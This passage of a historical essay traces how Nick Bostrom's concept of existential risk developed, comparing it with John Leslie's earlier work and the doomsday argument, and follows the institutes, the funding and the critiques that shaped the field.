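| Nanotechnology | "Grey goo", probably two or three centuries away | Bangs 1 and 6 |
| Machine intelligence | Computers replace humans, perhaps because people want them to | Bang 4 and shriek 2 |
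| Particle accelerators | Experiments destroy the Earth or the galaxy | Bang 8 |
| Asteroids and comets | Listed | Bang 10 |
| Runaway greenhouse warming | Could be fatal | Bang 11 |
| Loss of the ozone layer | Could be disastrous, especially through its effect on ocean plankton | Thinning is his example of an endurable global harm |
| Supernovae and volcanoes | Listed | Left out as too unlikely |
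| Refusal to have children | Listed | Left out as too unlikely |
| Hostile aliens | Listed | Whimper 2 |
| Shutdown of a simulated world | Not listed | Bang 3 |
| A lasting regime that blocks progress | Not listed | Crunch 2 |

Ten of Bostrom's eleven bangs have some counterpart in Leslie's list, the exception being the shutdown of a simulated world. Even the entry for unforeseen dangers has one, since Leslie twice lists "something-we-know-not-what". Both men illustrate the danger of disease by imagining a more contagious AIDS.

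Leslie and Bostrom had very different priorities, though. Leslie gave pollution, ozone loss and warming a prominent place and thought they might combine into a general environmental collapse. Bostrom put runaway warming last among the bangs and considered milder warming endurable. Leslie expected grey goo to be centuries away, while Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first.

Leslie's first concern about artificial intelligence was with ordinary computers, which helped control nuclear weapons and ran information systems that might break down. He also reported that many people in the field expected machines to overtake humans during the coming century. Several of them thought it might be good if computers then replaced everybody, and at least one expert had announced that he was working towards this. Leslie suspected them of bad philosophy, because computers might never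 be conscious, however clever they became, and their lives would then not be worth living.

In Leslie's summary, the main danger is that people will deliberately hand the world over to machines, whereas Bostrom's superintelligence kills them because its programmers made a mistake. Leslie also asked whether intelligent machines would have to be conscious for their survival to matter, a question Bostrom's definition leaves open. He thought a takeover by unconscious machines would leave nobody whose life was worth anything.

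Leslie also estimated the probability of extinction. In his newspaper summary, he first put the risk within five centuries at about 5 per cent, then raised it to 40 per cent because of the doomsday argument, which uses people's position in history as evidence about the future. In the book, he was inclined to put the chance of survival "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which leaves a risk of 30 per cent. In *John Leslie, The End Of The World*, a critical notice of the book, Smith (1998) reports that Leslie privately confirmed the starting figure of 5 per cent to him. Bracewell complained that Leslie had discussed risk assessment at length and then merely announced what he felt inclined to say, instead of combining the separate risks using actuarial methods.

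Without the doomsday argument, which Bostrom did not rely on, Leslie's estimate falls from 30 per cent to only 5, below Bostrom's minimum of 25. Bostrom's figure may be higher partly because he included outcomes other than extinction and set no deadline. The rest of the difference would have to come from a more pessimistic view of the threats themselves, especially the new technologies.

Leslie's ethics were more developed than Bostrom's. Many philosophers held that morality only settles conflicts between people who exist, and that possible people have no right to be born. On their view, if the loss of the ozone layer ended the human race, the generations who would have followed could not complain, since they would never exist. Leslie rejected this view and thought such theories could be dangerous if people took philosophers seriously. *Risking human extinction* (Leslie, 1999) still lists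 these theories as a threat, after high-energy physics experiments.

Tännsjö (1997), in *Doom soon?*, sympathised with the main argument of Leslie's book but objected that it neglected the repugnant conclusion. In population ethics, this is Derek Parfit's name for the result that, if more lives worth living always make the world better, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one that flourishes. The objection matters for anyone who measures the badness of extinction by the number of lives that would never begin.

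Bostrom says little about the ethics of human extinction and refers readers to Leslie's fourth chapter. He does note that counting the welfare of future generations multiplies the harm of an existential disaster, by a factor that depends on how much one discounts distant benefits. He also cites Leslie for the size of the world's plutonium stock, the history of mass extinctions, President Kennedy's estimate of the chance of war and the doomsday argument. All these citations concern extinction or the risk of nuclear war. Bostrom attached the footnote praising the book to his list of bangs, and he does not cite Leslie in his sections on crunches, shrieks and whimpers. Those sections would have been the natural place to credit Leslie if Bostrom had found the idea of lost potential in his work.

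### The doomsday argument

In the early 1980s, the cosmologist Brandon Carter devised the argument that moved Leslie from 5 per cent to 30 or 40. Bostrom (1997), in *The Doomsday argument*, explained it to the Extropians list with two urns. One holds ten numbered balls and the other a million, but you don't know which is which. You draw a ball from the left urn, and it is number 7. The chance of that was one in ten if the urn holds ten balls, but one in a million if it holds a million. If the two possibilities were equally likely before the draw, the probability that the left urn holds ten balls is now 99.999 per cent.

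The next step is to replace the balls with people, numbered in order of birth. Somebody alive today is roughly number 60 billion. If the total number of people who will ever live can only be 100 billion or 10 trillion, any particular number up to 100 billion is a hundred times as likely to be yours if the total is the smaller one. Leslie's 5 per cent for the smaller total is equivalent to odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying by a hundred turns them into 500 to 95, so the probability that humanity will end early rises to about 84 per cent.

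Leslie stopped well short of this because, as Smith reports, he thought the universe might well be significantly indeterminist. The number of balls in an urn is fixed before anyone draws, so if the number of people who will ever live is not yet fixed, the comparison is weaker and the adjustment should be smaller.

Someone on the list soon questioned why Bostrom assumed a 50 per cent starting probability of doomsday. Bostrom answered the next day that he had chosen it only to keep the mathematics easy. The argument works with any starting probability above zero, although a very low one may still be low afterwards.

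Philosophers had been debating the doomsday argument for some years. Dennis Dieks criticised it in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 1992, Leslie published on it in *Mind* the same year, and William Eckhardt criticised it there in 1993. Antony Flew, reviewing Leslie's book in *Philosophy*, found the argument "manifestly valid", but Tännsjö was not convinced. In *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking* (*Mind*, 1999), Bostrom defended it against five objections by Korb and Oliver. He also discussed it in his doctoral work, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000), which presents a theory of how to reason when the evidence depends on somebody being there to observe it.

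Human extinction was therefore a subject in academic philosophy well before Bostrom's talk in Palo Alto. Yet in 2002 he still complained that there was more scholarly work on the life habits of the dung fly than on existential risks. The complaint is understandable, since a philosopher could contribute to the doomsday debate by analysing thought experiments about urns, without knowing anything about viruses or deciding whether extinction would be bad.

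Bostrom had a particular reason to care about the argument, which he told the extropians was "a potential refutation of the core of the transhumanist world-view". Transhumanists hoped for a long future in space with an enormous population, and the larger the population they expected, the more surprising it was that they had been born so early.

In the 2002 paper he set the argument aside, writing that it might be theoretically sound but that some of the conditions for applying it were not satisfied. He didn't name them there, but two conditions appear in his other writings. One is that humanity is not one of several civilisations with different lifespans. In 1997 he told the list that the argument would fail if a short-lived race and a long-lived race both existed. Each race would then have a person number 60 billion, so you could not tell from that number which race you belonged to.

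The other condition concerns the reference class, the group of observers from which people should think of themselves as drawn at random. In "The Doomsday Argument", a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Bostrom derives the result by assuming that this class includes all observers. If posthumans belong in a separate class, trillions of them could live in the future without making people today unusually early members of their own class.

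The doomsday argument remains disputed. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* argues that the urn version is far more pessimistic than Carter's own principles justify. In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen finds a "crucial flaw" in Carter and Leslie's version but develops a related argument that he thinks avoids it.

Even if the argument is sound, it is evidence against a very large total number of people, which is not quite evidence for early extinction. Ten million survivors who lived for a century each would need a million years to add another 100 billion people to the total. A small, stagnant population could therefore last a very long time without making our position in history remarkable. Leslie's conclusion in his 2010 article *The Risk that Humans Will Soon Be Extinct* allows for this. He wrote that humanity's chances of colonising the galaxy "cannot be high". A permanent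 failure to colonise it could well be an existential disaster in Bostrom's sense. But in 1996 Leslie had presented the argument as a warning of "Doom Soon", by which he meant extinction.

### Earlier writers on lost potential

Several people before Bostrom had argued that the worst thing about extinction is the future it would prevent. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that extinction would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes from a Utilitarian point of view". A utilitarian who adds up everyone's happiness has to include people not yet born, and extinction would remove all of theirs. In the 1980s, Carl Sagan calculated that some 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years, assuming a steady population of five billion and lifespans of a hundred years.

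Jonathan Schell made a similar point about nuclear war in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). Moynihan credits him with stressing the moral significance of closing off humanity's entire future. Schell was plainly describing lost potential, and he reached a far larger public than Bostrom's paper did at first. But he was writing about one danger, and he feared losing the future through human extinction.

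Parfit gave the argument its best-known form two years later in *Reasons and Persons*. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people would think the opposite. His reason was that civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth could remain habitable for at least another billion years. He believed that utilitarians would agree, and so would people who care most about the sciences, the arts and moral progress, since humanity may have achieved only a small part of what is possible in each.

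That second reason is very close to Bostrom's "potential", because it concerns what humanity might accomplish as well as how many people might live. But Parfit does not add that, if most of the loss lies in unrealised achievements, it matters a great deal whether the surviving 1 per cent ever rebuild. A war whose survivors remained hunter-gatherers until the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable would prevent nearly as much of this achievement as a war that killed everyone. Parfit's comparison includes only one outcome with survivors, while Bostrom distinguishes survivors who recover from those who never do.

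According to Moynihan, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane noted around 1930 that if civilisation collapsed and humanity survived, there was no guarantee that an advanced civilisation would arise again. This is the central idea behind Bostrom's first crunch. Moynihan credits Haldane and the physicist J. D. Bernal with the first coherent synthesis of ideas about long-term potential, existential risk, transhumanism and the settlement of space. "Existential risk" is Moynihan's label for what they discussed, and it may make them sound more like Bostrom than they were. Still, they are the best candidates for having had most of his idea seventy years earlier, and like him they discussed it alongside hopes of improving the human body and leaving the Earth.

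Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930) has an even larger scale, following a succession of human species over two billion years. In Beard and Torres's summary, *Homo sapiens* dwindles to 35 people, who split into two groups, and a new species eventually descends from them. Stapledon thus separated the fate of *Homo sapiens* from the fate of intelligent life, as Bostrom's definition does. In *Star Maker* (1937) he compared the ways in which different civilisations might destroy themselves. But both books are fiction, and a novelist can show what a lost future would be like without working out which outcomes to group together or which risks to reduce first.

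Bostrom acknowledges Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) as a well-known scenario of the crunch in which a static social order halts progress. Huxley's citizens live in comfort, but their society no longer progresses. His readers could easily see that something had gone badly wrong, although few would have put it in the same category as an asteroid impact.

Bostrom made that category explicit. In the works described by Moynihan and by Beard and Torres, the nearest precedents are for bangs, where humanity dies out, and crunches, where it gets stuck. Precedents are harder to find for the shriek, a technologically successful future that realises only a narrow part of what was possible. People would call that future a disaster only if they had a very high estimate of what was possible, as transhumanists did.

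## How the concept entered academic philosophy

Few academic philosophers shared the transhumanists' estimate of what was possible. Yet by 2013, Oxford and Cambridge both had research centres that studied existential risk, and Bostrom was thanking Derek Parfit for comments on his work. Bostrom gained this acceptance partly by publishing a second paper in 2003, which leaves out nearly all the disasters in his 2002 paper and concentrates on why they would matter.

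### A Yale address and a transhumanist journal

Bostrom was in Yale's philosophy department when the first paper came out, and he listed that affiliation under his name. The journal had much less standing than the university. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* belonged to the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom had co-founded. Oxford's repository lists the paper's publisher as the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He co-founded that too, according to *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, an account of his influence that the University of Oxford submitted to the national assessment of British research. Anonymous referees had read the paper, which probably means that people who knew the subject thought it competent, but this isn't evidence that a sceptical philosopher would have passed it.

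The paper's 104 references better indicate how academic it was. A few of them could go in more than one row of this table.

| Kind of source | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Journal articles | 34 | *Mind*, *Nature*, *Risk Analysis* |
| Non-fiction books and chapters | 29 | Leslie's *The End of the World*, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* |
| Working papers, conference papers and manuscripts | 16 | Hanson on the Great Filter |
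| Web documents and reports | 14 | Yudkowsky's *Friendly AI*, Foresight's safety guidelines |
| Magazine pieces | 8 | Joy in *Wired* |
| Novels and films | 3 | *Brave New World*, *Dr. Strangelove* |

Journals and non-fiction books make up about 60 per cent of the list, but Bostrom relies on them more for some topics than for others. On the collapse of empty space he cites *Physical Review D*, *Physics Letters B* and *Nature*, and on people's overconfidence he cites several psychology journals. On superintelligence he cites eight works: three by Moravec, one of his own, and one each by Kurzweil, Vinge, Yudkowsky, and Hanson with several co-authors. Two of the eight appeared in the movement's own publications, *Extropy Online* and the *Journal of Transhumanism*. On the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology he depends mainly on Drexler, Freitas and Gubrud.

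Bostrom's scholarly support is weakest for the technologies that worried him most. This was hard to avoid in 2001, when hardly anyone else was writing about them. But a philosopher who distrusted Drexler and Moravec had little reason to accept Bostrom's ranking, no matter how many journals Bostrom cited on other points.

### "Astronomical Waste"

In 2003 Bostrom became a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's philosophy faculty and published a seven-page paper in *Utilitas*, a journal on utilitarianism. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimated how much good people lose by being slow to settle space. He thanked Hanson and Ćirković for comments, as well as the moral philosophers John Broome, Roger Crisp and James Lenman.

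He starts with the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, and assumes it contains about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time. If each person lived a hundred years, that would be 10²³ lives a century, or more than ten trillion for every second of delay.

This is the cautious version. The other version assumes that minds can run on computers. A star could power about 10⁴² operations a second with advanced nanotechnology, and a human brain needs about 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸. Bostrom puts the loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second. (The division gives nearer 3 × 10²⁸, but he says himself that the exact numbers don't matter.)

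Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian who believed this should put safety ahead of speed, because people might never settle space at all. If a settled supercluster would flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 per cent of that future. Raising the probability of settlement by one percentage point would gain at least as much. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom says that one percentage point of safety is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

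No policy is likely to delay anything by more than a few decades. On the same assumptions, even a century of waiting would lose only one ten-millionth of the future, and a very small improvement in safety would make up for it. For someone who accepts this ethics, the loss from waiting hardly matters, so Leitl and Yudkowsky's argument in 2001 comes down to whether waiting would make people safer.

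The conclusion is different on a person-affecting view, which is mainly concerned with people who exist now or will exist anyway. On this view, the harm of sudden extinction is the loss of perhaps 40 years, on average, from each of six billion lives. Bostrom considers this a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

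He adds that some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the settled universe, if medicine defeats ageing or a singularity arrives in time. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below about 1 per cent. Those people would have an enormous amount to gain, but only if the technology came before they died, so they would have to balance safety against speed.

This is the most transhumanist part of the paper, and it cites Vinge, Kurzweil, Moravec and Drexler. A reader who finds it silly can ignore it without weakening the main argument. The argument doesn't need the computer minds either, since the cautious estimate counts only biological people. Bostrom never uses the word "posthuman" in the paper, although he repeats his 2002 definition of existential risk exactly.

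Moral philosophers already knew how to discuss the remaining claims, which are that future lives would be worth living, that their value adds up, and that a life counts for as much in a million years as it does now. The argument also assumes some chance that people could settle other stars, which is a forecast, but a much vaguer one than a ranking of eleven possible causes of human extinction.

Bostrom says that someone who values friendship, art or noble character instead of pleasure can reach the same result, provided that more of these things is better. He also says the argument still holds if future goods are discounted somewhat. That seems right for his claim that delay wastes a great deal, but discounting greatly changes how much delay a gain in safety is worth. If people valued a good 0.1 per cent less for each year they had to wait for it, one percentage point of safety would be worth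 a delay of about ten years, not ten million.

Philosophers could also reject Bostrom's argument on familiar grounds, without taking a position on nanotechnology. Beard and Torres quote Jan Narveson's remark that utilitarians are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Lenman, who had commented on the draft, has argued that it largely doesn't matter when humanity dies out, as long as it doesn't happen too soon.

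### Rees and Posner

Martin Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, was one of two well-known authors outside the transhumanist groups who reached similar concerns at about the same time. In *Our Final Century* (2003), he discussed artificial intelligence, biological weapons, nanotechnology and high-energy physics, and put civilisation's chance of surviving the next hundred years at perhaps 50 per cent. Beard and Torres think this figure has little scientific value but say it attracted both scholars and the public to the subject. Rees's estimate isn't directly comparable with Bostrom's 25 per cent, because a civilisation might collapse and later recover.

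Richard Posner, an American judge known for applying economics to law, published *Catastrophe* in 2004. According to the encyclopedia article *Global catastrophic risk*, he grouped events that could cause "utter overthrow or ruin" on a global scale, and argued on cost-benefit grounds that they deserve special attention.

Such dangers can look serious in a cost-benefit analysis even if future generations count for nothing. For example, a hypothetical one-in-a-million chance each year of killing six billion people amounts to 6,000 expected deaths a year, which would interest a regulator. An economist can accept that calculation without considering whether humanity might someday settle other galaxies.

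Rees and Posner shared the worry about new technologies, which makes it hard to dismiss as a transhumanist obsession. They give less support to the rest of Bostrom's category. Both wrote about ruin, and someone can fear ruin without agreeing that it would be a disaster if humanity lived comfortably but never became posthuman.

### The Oxford institute and the 2008 volume

Oxford established the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, initially for three years. The founding money came from James Martin, an entrepreneur who saw this as a "make or break century", through the interdisciplinary school that then carried his name. Anders Sandberg, who worked at the institute from the beginning, later wrote its history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), which he warned was not unbiased. He remembers the early years as short of money. Apart from Bostrom there were only three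 salaried researchers, and they felt strong pressure to write "academically legible" papers.

The Oxford group's first major project was on ways to improve people's thinking, not existential risk. It was part of research on the ethics of human enhancement that the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. Sandberg says they delivered what the grant required while keeping some time for the questions that really interested them. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books, though some of this work may have been done more to satisfy funders than to study the institute's main subjects.

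In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Ćirković. Its three main parts cover risks from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts. Global catastrophic risk is a wider category than existential risk, since a catastrophe can be global without threatening the species or its long-term prospects. An expert on pandemics or nuclear war could therefore write a chapter without accepting Bostrom's definition or having any view about posthumanity.

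The conference that July, where Sandberg and Bostrom ran their survey, also brought in people from outside the movement. Yudkowsky took part, but so did Joseph Cirincione, who headed a foundation working against nuclear proliferation, and Sir Crispin Tickell, who directed a policy programme at Martin's school.

Bostrom also advised companies and governments. In 2010 he advised Amlin, an insurance company, which later contributed £900,000 to a joint project with the institute on systemic risk, the danger that a failure in one part of a connected system will spread to the rest. This subject is related to existential risk as he had defined it in 2002, but distinct from it.

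Artificial intelligence became central to the institute's research somewhat later. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk in general, but the chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute held its first conference specifically on AI in January 2011 and hired two technical researchers on AI safety over the next two years.

### Cambridge, and the 2013 paper

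The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge dates from 2012. The University of Oxford claimed that Bostrom's work had inspired it. Oxford had an interest in saying so, because it was trying to show its philosophers' influence, but the centre did take his term for its name, and he served as an external adviser.

The following year Bostrom restated the whole case in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), published in the policy journal *Global Policy*. He replaced the bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers with new classes and gave arguments for readers who were not utilitarians. One argument drew on the philosopher Robert Adams's view of humanity's future as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty. Another was that each generation has inherited a civilisation and should pass it on.

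He also argued that people may be deeply mistaken about what is valuable. If so, they have good reason to keep their options open until they understand more, and an existential disaster would permanently close those options. This argument needs fewer ethical assumptions than his 2003 one, but it still assumes that later generations would use their options reasonably well.

Bostrom still makes the utilitarian case, with new numbers. If a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, there would be room for about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives on average. He does a similar calculation for simulated minds, giving his estimate of 10⁵² lives only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and concludes that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage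 point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives.

Bostrom's own figures give a result ten billion times larger than the one he states. Beard and Torres quote the sentence without correcting it. The slip doesn't change his conclusion, which is a little worrying, because an argument unaffected by an error this large will also be unaffected by very poor evidence about whether a particular project reduces the risk. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". A stranger promises to create immense happiness if you hand over your wallet. You almost certainly don't believe him, but the promised benefit is so large that the expected value favours paying. Bostrom admits in a note that very small probabilities raise unresolved problems for this kind of ethics.

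### Three waves of research

Beard and Torres divide the field's history up to 2020 into three overlapping waves. They date the start of the transhumanist wave to the 2002 paper. Researchers in that wave typically studied one danger at a time, traced the steps from its cause to a catastrophe, and looked for a step they could block. They also used arguments about observers, such as the doomsday argument.

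Effective altruists took up the concept next. Their movement, which grew quickly after 2009, tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Its members choose causes by asking how important, neglected and tractable each one is. At first they concentrated on global poverty. Many later concluded that they should try to influence the very long run, because most of the people who will ever live may live in the future. This position is called longtermism.

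In 2015 the researchers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed a different definition of existential risk. They counted as an existential catastrophe any event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value. For example, a totalitarian government might take over the world and look unshakeable, but fall after three hundred years. Bostrom's definition would exclude the takeover because the damage was not permanent, while theirs could include it because it made a good future much less likely at the time.

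Researchers in the third wave focus less on ethics and more on how societies break down. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, who worked on disaster law and policy in Copenhagen, distinguish a hazard from people's vulnerability and exposure to it. If a supervolcano erupts, the eruption is the hazard, the loss of sunlight around the world is the exposure, and the dependence of billions of people on a few harvests is the vulnerability. Bostrom left supervolcanoes off his 2002 list, but on this approach even a smaller shock might be fatal if society was already fragile.

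Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and researcher, complained that researchers in the field preferred "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to a discipline. She wanted more work on slow problems such as soil erosion, overfishing and population growth. These slow problems are more likely to cause serious harm, though it is less clear how any of them would end humanity.

The scheme describes styles of research better than periods, and Beard and Torres themselves say that scholars move between the waves. For example, they discuss Rees's 2003 book among the warnings of concerned scientists, before the transhumanist wave, but they treat a 2018 paper from the Cambridge centre, which he wrote with five others, as typical of the latest wave. In that paper, Rees and his co-authors classify disasters by which vital system fails, how the failure spreads and why nobody stops it.

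### Arguments, money and respectability

One explanation for the concept's success is that people found the arguments convincing. Effective altruists had no prior commitment to transhumanism, and many became concerned about existential risk by reasoning about future generations. Hilary Greaves, a philosopher of physics at Oxford, moved into moral philosophy to have more effect on the world, and in 2018 she set up the university's Global Priorities Institute.

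But good arguments had long been available. Parfit made a very similar case in 1984, and Leslie devoted a book to it in 1996, but neither led anyone to found an institute. Beard and Torres also say that most philosophers reject the impersonal ethics behind effective altruism, which counts a possible future person's happiness the same as anyone else's. The arguments seem to have convinced a committed minority but not the profession as a whole.

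Funding helps explain what that minority was able to do. By July 2022 the Oxford institute had received more than $20 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker close to effective altruism, and nearly $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum page *Future of Humanity Institute*. Surf Wiki lists Elon Musk, the European Research Council and the Leverhulme Trust among the institute's other large funders. Beard and Torres credit effective altruists with supporting existing institutes and helping to found new ones, including the Cambridge centre. They also suggest that researchers may have withheld criticism for fear of losing this support.

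The source of the money mattered as well as the amount. According to a comment that Sandberg reproduces, the institute's early output was scattered because it lacked unrestricted funds, which forced its researchers to chase academic grants for less relevant work. Private donors could pay for research on existential risk directly, and presumably did so because they accepted some version of the argument, so persuasion and money are compatible explanations. Bostrom and his colleagues could continue their work without convincing most philosophers, as long as they convinced a few people who could pay salaries.

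The remaining explanation is that a transhumanist idea acquired respectable vocabulary, and there is some evidence for this. "Global catastrophic risk" sounds like a subject for government study, and in 2013 Bostrom wrote of "technological maturity" where he had once written of posthumanity. Sandberg's remark about legible papers shows that the institute's staff were well aware of how they looked to other academics.

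The new vocabulary probably made it easier for specialists in other fields to join in, but it is unlikely to have been the main reason for the concept's success. The institute's first large public grant came from the European Union and was for research on human enhancement, a core transhumanist subject. The EU would have been unlikely to fund this if the association with transhumanism had been the main obstacle to the concept's acceptance. Bostrom was also still writing openly about the old themes of simulated minds, nanotechnology and superintelligence in 2013.

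Donors and institutes best explain why the field grew when it did, and those donors chose this cause over others because of the arguments for it.

### The closure of the Oxford institute, and research since

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*, the institute's final report attributed the closure to bureaucratic obstacles. Sandberg wrote that report as a member of the institute, so it gives only one side of a dispute with the university. If he is right, rich donors were not enough to keep the institute open without the university's cooperation.

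Research continued elsewhere, and in May 2025 two members of the Cambridge centre published a review of the field in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025). They thanked staff from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council for their support, so the centre by then had contacts in the organisations that deal with ordinary disasters.

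Two months later, the geoscience journal *Earth System Dynamics* published *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the literature. The authors' affiliations included the Cambridge centre, German universities and an American organisation that studies how to feed people after a global disaster. The 2024 preprint covers 3,437 documents from the OpenAlex database and describes considerable growth over two decades.

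The total includes work on global catastrophes that humanity would survive, so the literature on existential risk in Bostrom's sense must be smaller. The total also can't be compared directly with the counts Bostrom took from the Scopus database in August 2012, when he complained that academics still gave the subject far less attention than many less important ones. OpenAlex and Scopus cover different publications, and a document in OpenAlex isn't necessarily a peer-reviewed paper.

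## Does the concept depend on transhumanist values?

Geoscientists and disaster planners can study global catastrophes without wanting anyone to become posthuman. It is less clear whether they can use Bostrom's concept of existential risk without adopting some of his values, because his definitions of three of its four classes (crunches, shrieks and whimpers, but not bangs) mention posthumanity.

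### The case that it does

Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of the Cambridge centre made this criticism from inside the field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They call the field's original outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarians add up the well-being of everybody who will ever live, so they think a larger happy population is better. Strong longtermists think that, at least in some situations, people ought to choose whatever has the best effect on the distant future. Combined with the transhumanist hope that posthuman lives will be longer and happier than ours, these views imply that losing that future would outweigh almost anything that could happen to people today.

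Cremer and Kemp's best example is a world in which people live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's scheme puts this world in the same category as a nuclear war that soon kills everyone, and they expect many people to find that strange. They go too far when they say the scheme makes the two outcomes morally equivalent, since outcomes in the same category need not be equally bad. But they are right that the scheme counts the sustainable world as a disaster, which is hard to justify unless people ought to become something more than they are.

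They also argue that few people share this outlook. In a survey they cite, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results, and total utilitarians must be a smaller group. Of the 760 members who responded to a 2007 World Transhumanist Association survey, 90 per cent were men.

Cremer and Kemp grant that an unpopular view may be correct, but they worry that scholars who hold it advise governments on risks that everyone has to bear. This matters less for nuclear war, which nearly everybody wants to prevent, than for artificial intelligence. A transhumanist may see a long delay in developing AI as a threat to humanity's potential, while someone content with human life loses much less by waiting.

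In 2015 Torres only pointed out that "potential" has no neutral meaning, but later became one of the concept's harshest critics. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres and Sirius discuss how longtermists came to care so much about imaginary future people. TESCREAL is Torres's acronym for transhumanism and several related movements. Torres considers potential central to longtermism and traces the idea to the 2002 paper, where it meant the potential to become posthuman.

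Some effective altruists thought Torres's attacks were unfair. In *Is existential risk a useless category?*, a forum thread about one of Torres's papers, a commenter complained that Torres seemed to treat it as obvious that rejecting person-affecting views is monstrous. The complaint is reasonable, because Parfit and Leslie didn't need transhumanism to care about people who might never exist.

The literary scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object to the idea that humanity has a duty to keep advancing. In *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, they argue that Bostrom turns a possible posthuman future into an obligatory one. They repeat a story about Picasso, who reportedly said when he saw the cave paintings at Lascaux, "We have invented nothing." If art doesn't improve with technology, people with simple tools may already achieve much of what is worth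 achieving. Schuster and Woods add that nobody yet knows what much wider education in art and the environment could do for a society.

That argument challenges Bostrom's classes more than his general definition. The general definition refers only to the "potential" of intelligent life, which a reader could take to mean art, friendship or wisdom. His definition of a crunch rules out that reading because it specifies the potential to develop into posthumanity.

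In *Whose Survival?*, Højme (2019) raises a related doubt about whose values the concept represents. In his view, Bostrom's case rests on his own rule for moral action, population ethics derived from Parfit, and the assumption that general human values exist. Without that assumption, it is unclear who could say on humanity's behalf that a future had gone wrong.

### The case that it does not

People can think extinction would be terrible without accepting transhumanism. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge this and cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks causing extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma involved. She does not count the loss of people who would otherwise have been born. Someone could therefore reject all three beliefs in the techno-utopian approach and still want governments to prevent every one of Bostrom's bangs.

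The idea of lost potential also applies to cases unrelated to becoming posthuman. Suppose a world government enslaves nearly everybody, and its surveillance is so good that no revolt can ever succeed. Anyone who values freedom would call this a permanent disaster for humanity. It fits Bostrom's general definition, since he counts permanent enslavement as a terminal harm.

But Bostrom's classes give an odd account of why the tyranny is a disaster. If it also stops technological progress, it is a crunch because its subjects never become posthuman, not because they are enslaved. If the rulers allow progress and later enslave posthumans, it is a shriek. A reader who cares about the slavery can accept Bostrom's definition but reject the reasons built into his classes.

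Another way to avoid the problem is to use the term only for extinction. Torres quotes the website of the Cambridge centre, which said that an existential risk "threatens the existence of our entire species". On this definition, neither the peaceful billion-year world nor the unbreakable tyranny is an existential disaster. Excluding the tyranny is a serious drawback, even though the definition avoids arguments about value.

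### From posthumanity to technological maturity

Bostrom was still writing in terms of posthumanity in an essay he drafted in 2007. According to Schuster and Woods, the essay lists four possible futures for humanity (extinction, recurrent collapse, a plateau and posthumanity) and treats only the last as a worthy goal. In the 2013 paper, he instead defined his classes of existential risk by technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature.

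| 2002 | 2013 | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bang: intelligent life from Earth dies out in a sudden disaster | Human extinction: humanity dies out before technological maturity | The extinction no longer has to be sudden |
| Crunch: human life continues but never becomes posthuman | Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | The class now includes civilisations that keep collapsing and recovering |
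| Shriek: people reach only a very narrow form of posthumanity | Flawed realisation: humanity reaches technological maturity in an irredeemably flawed way | The test is the flaw, which need not be narrowness |
| Whimper: a posthuman civilisation gradually loses what people value | Subsequent ruination: a mature civilisation is ruined before it fulfils its potential | The ruin no longer has to be gradual |

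The 2013 scheme is tidier than the 2002 one. A scenario in which the survivors of a nuclear war dwindle for 50,000 years and then die out fits none of the 2002 classes, but it clearly belongs under human extinction in 2013. Yet the 2013 scheme depends even more on technology, since all four of its classes mention technological maturity, while three of the 2002 classes mention posthumanity.

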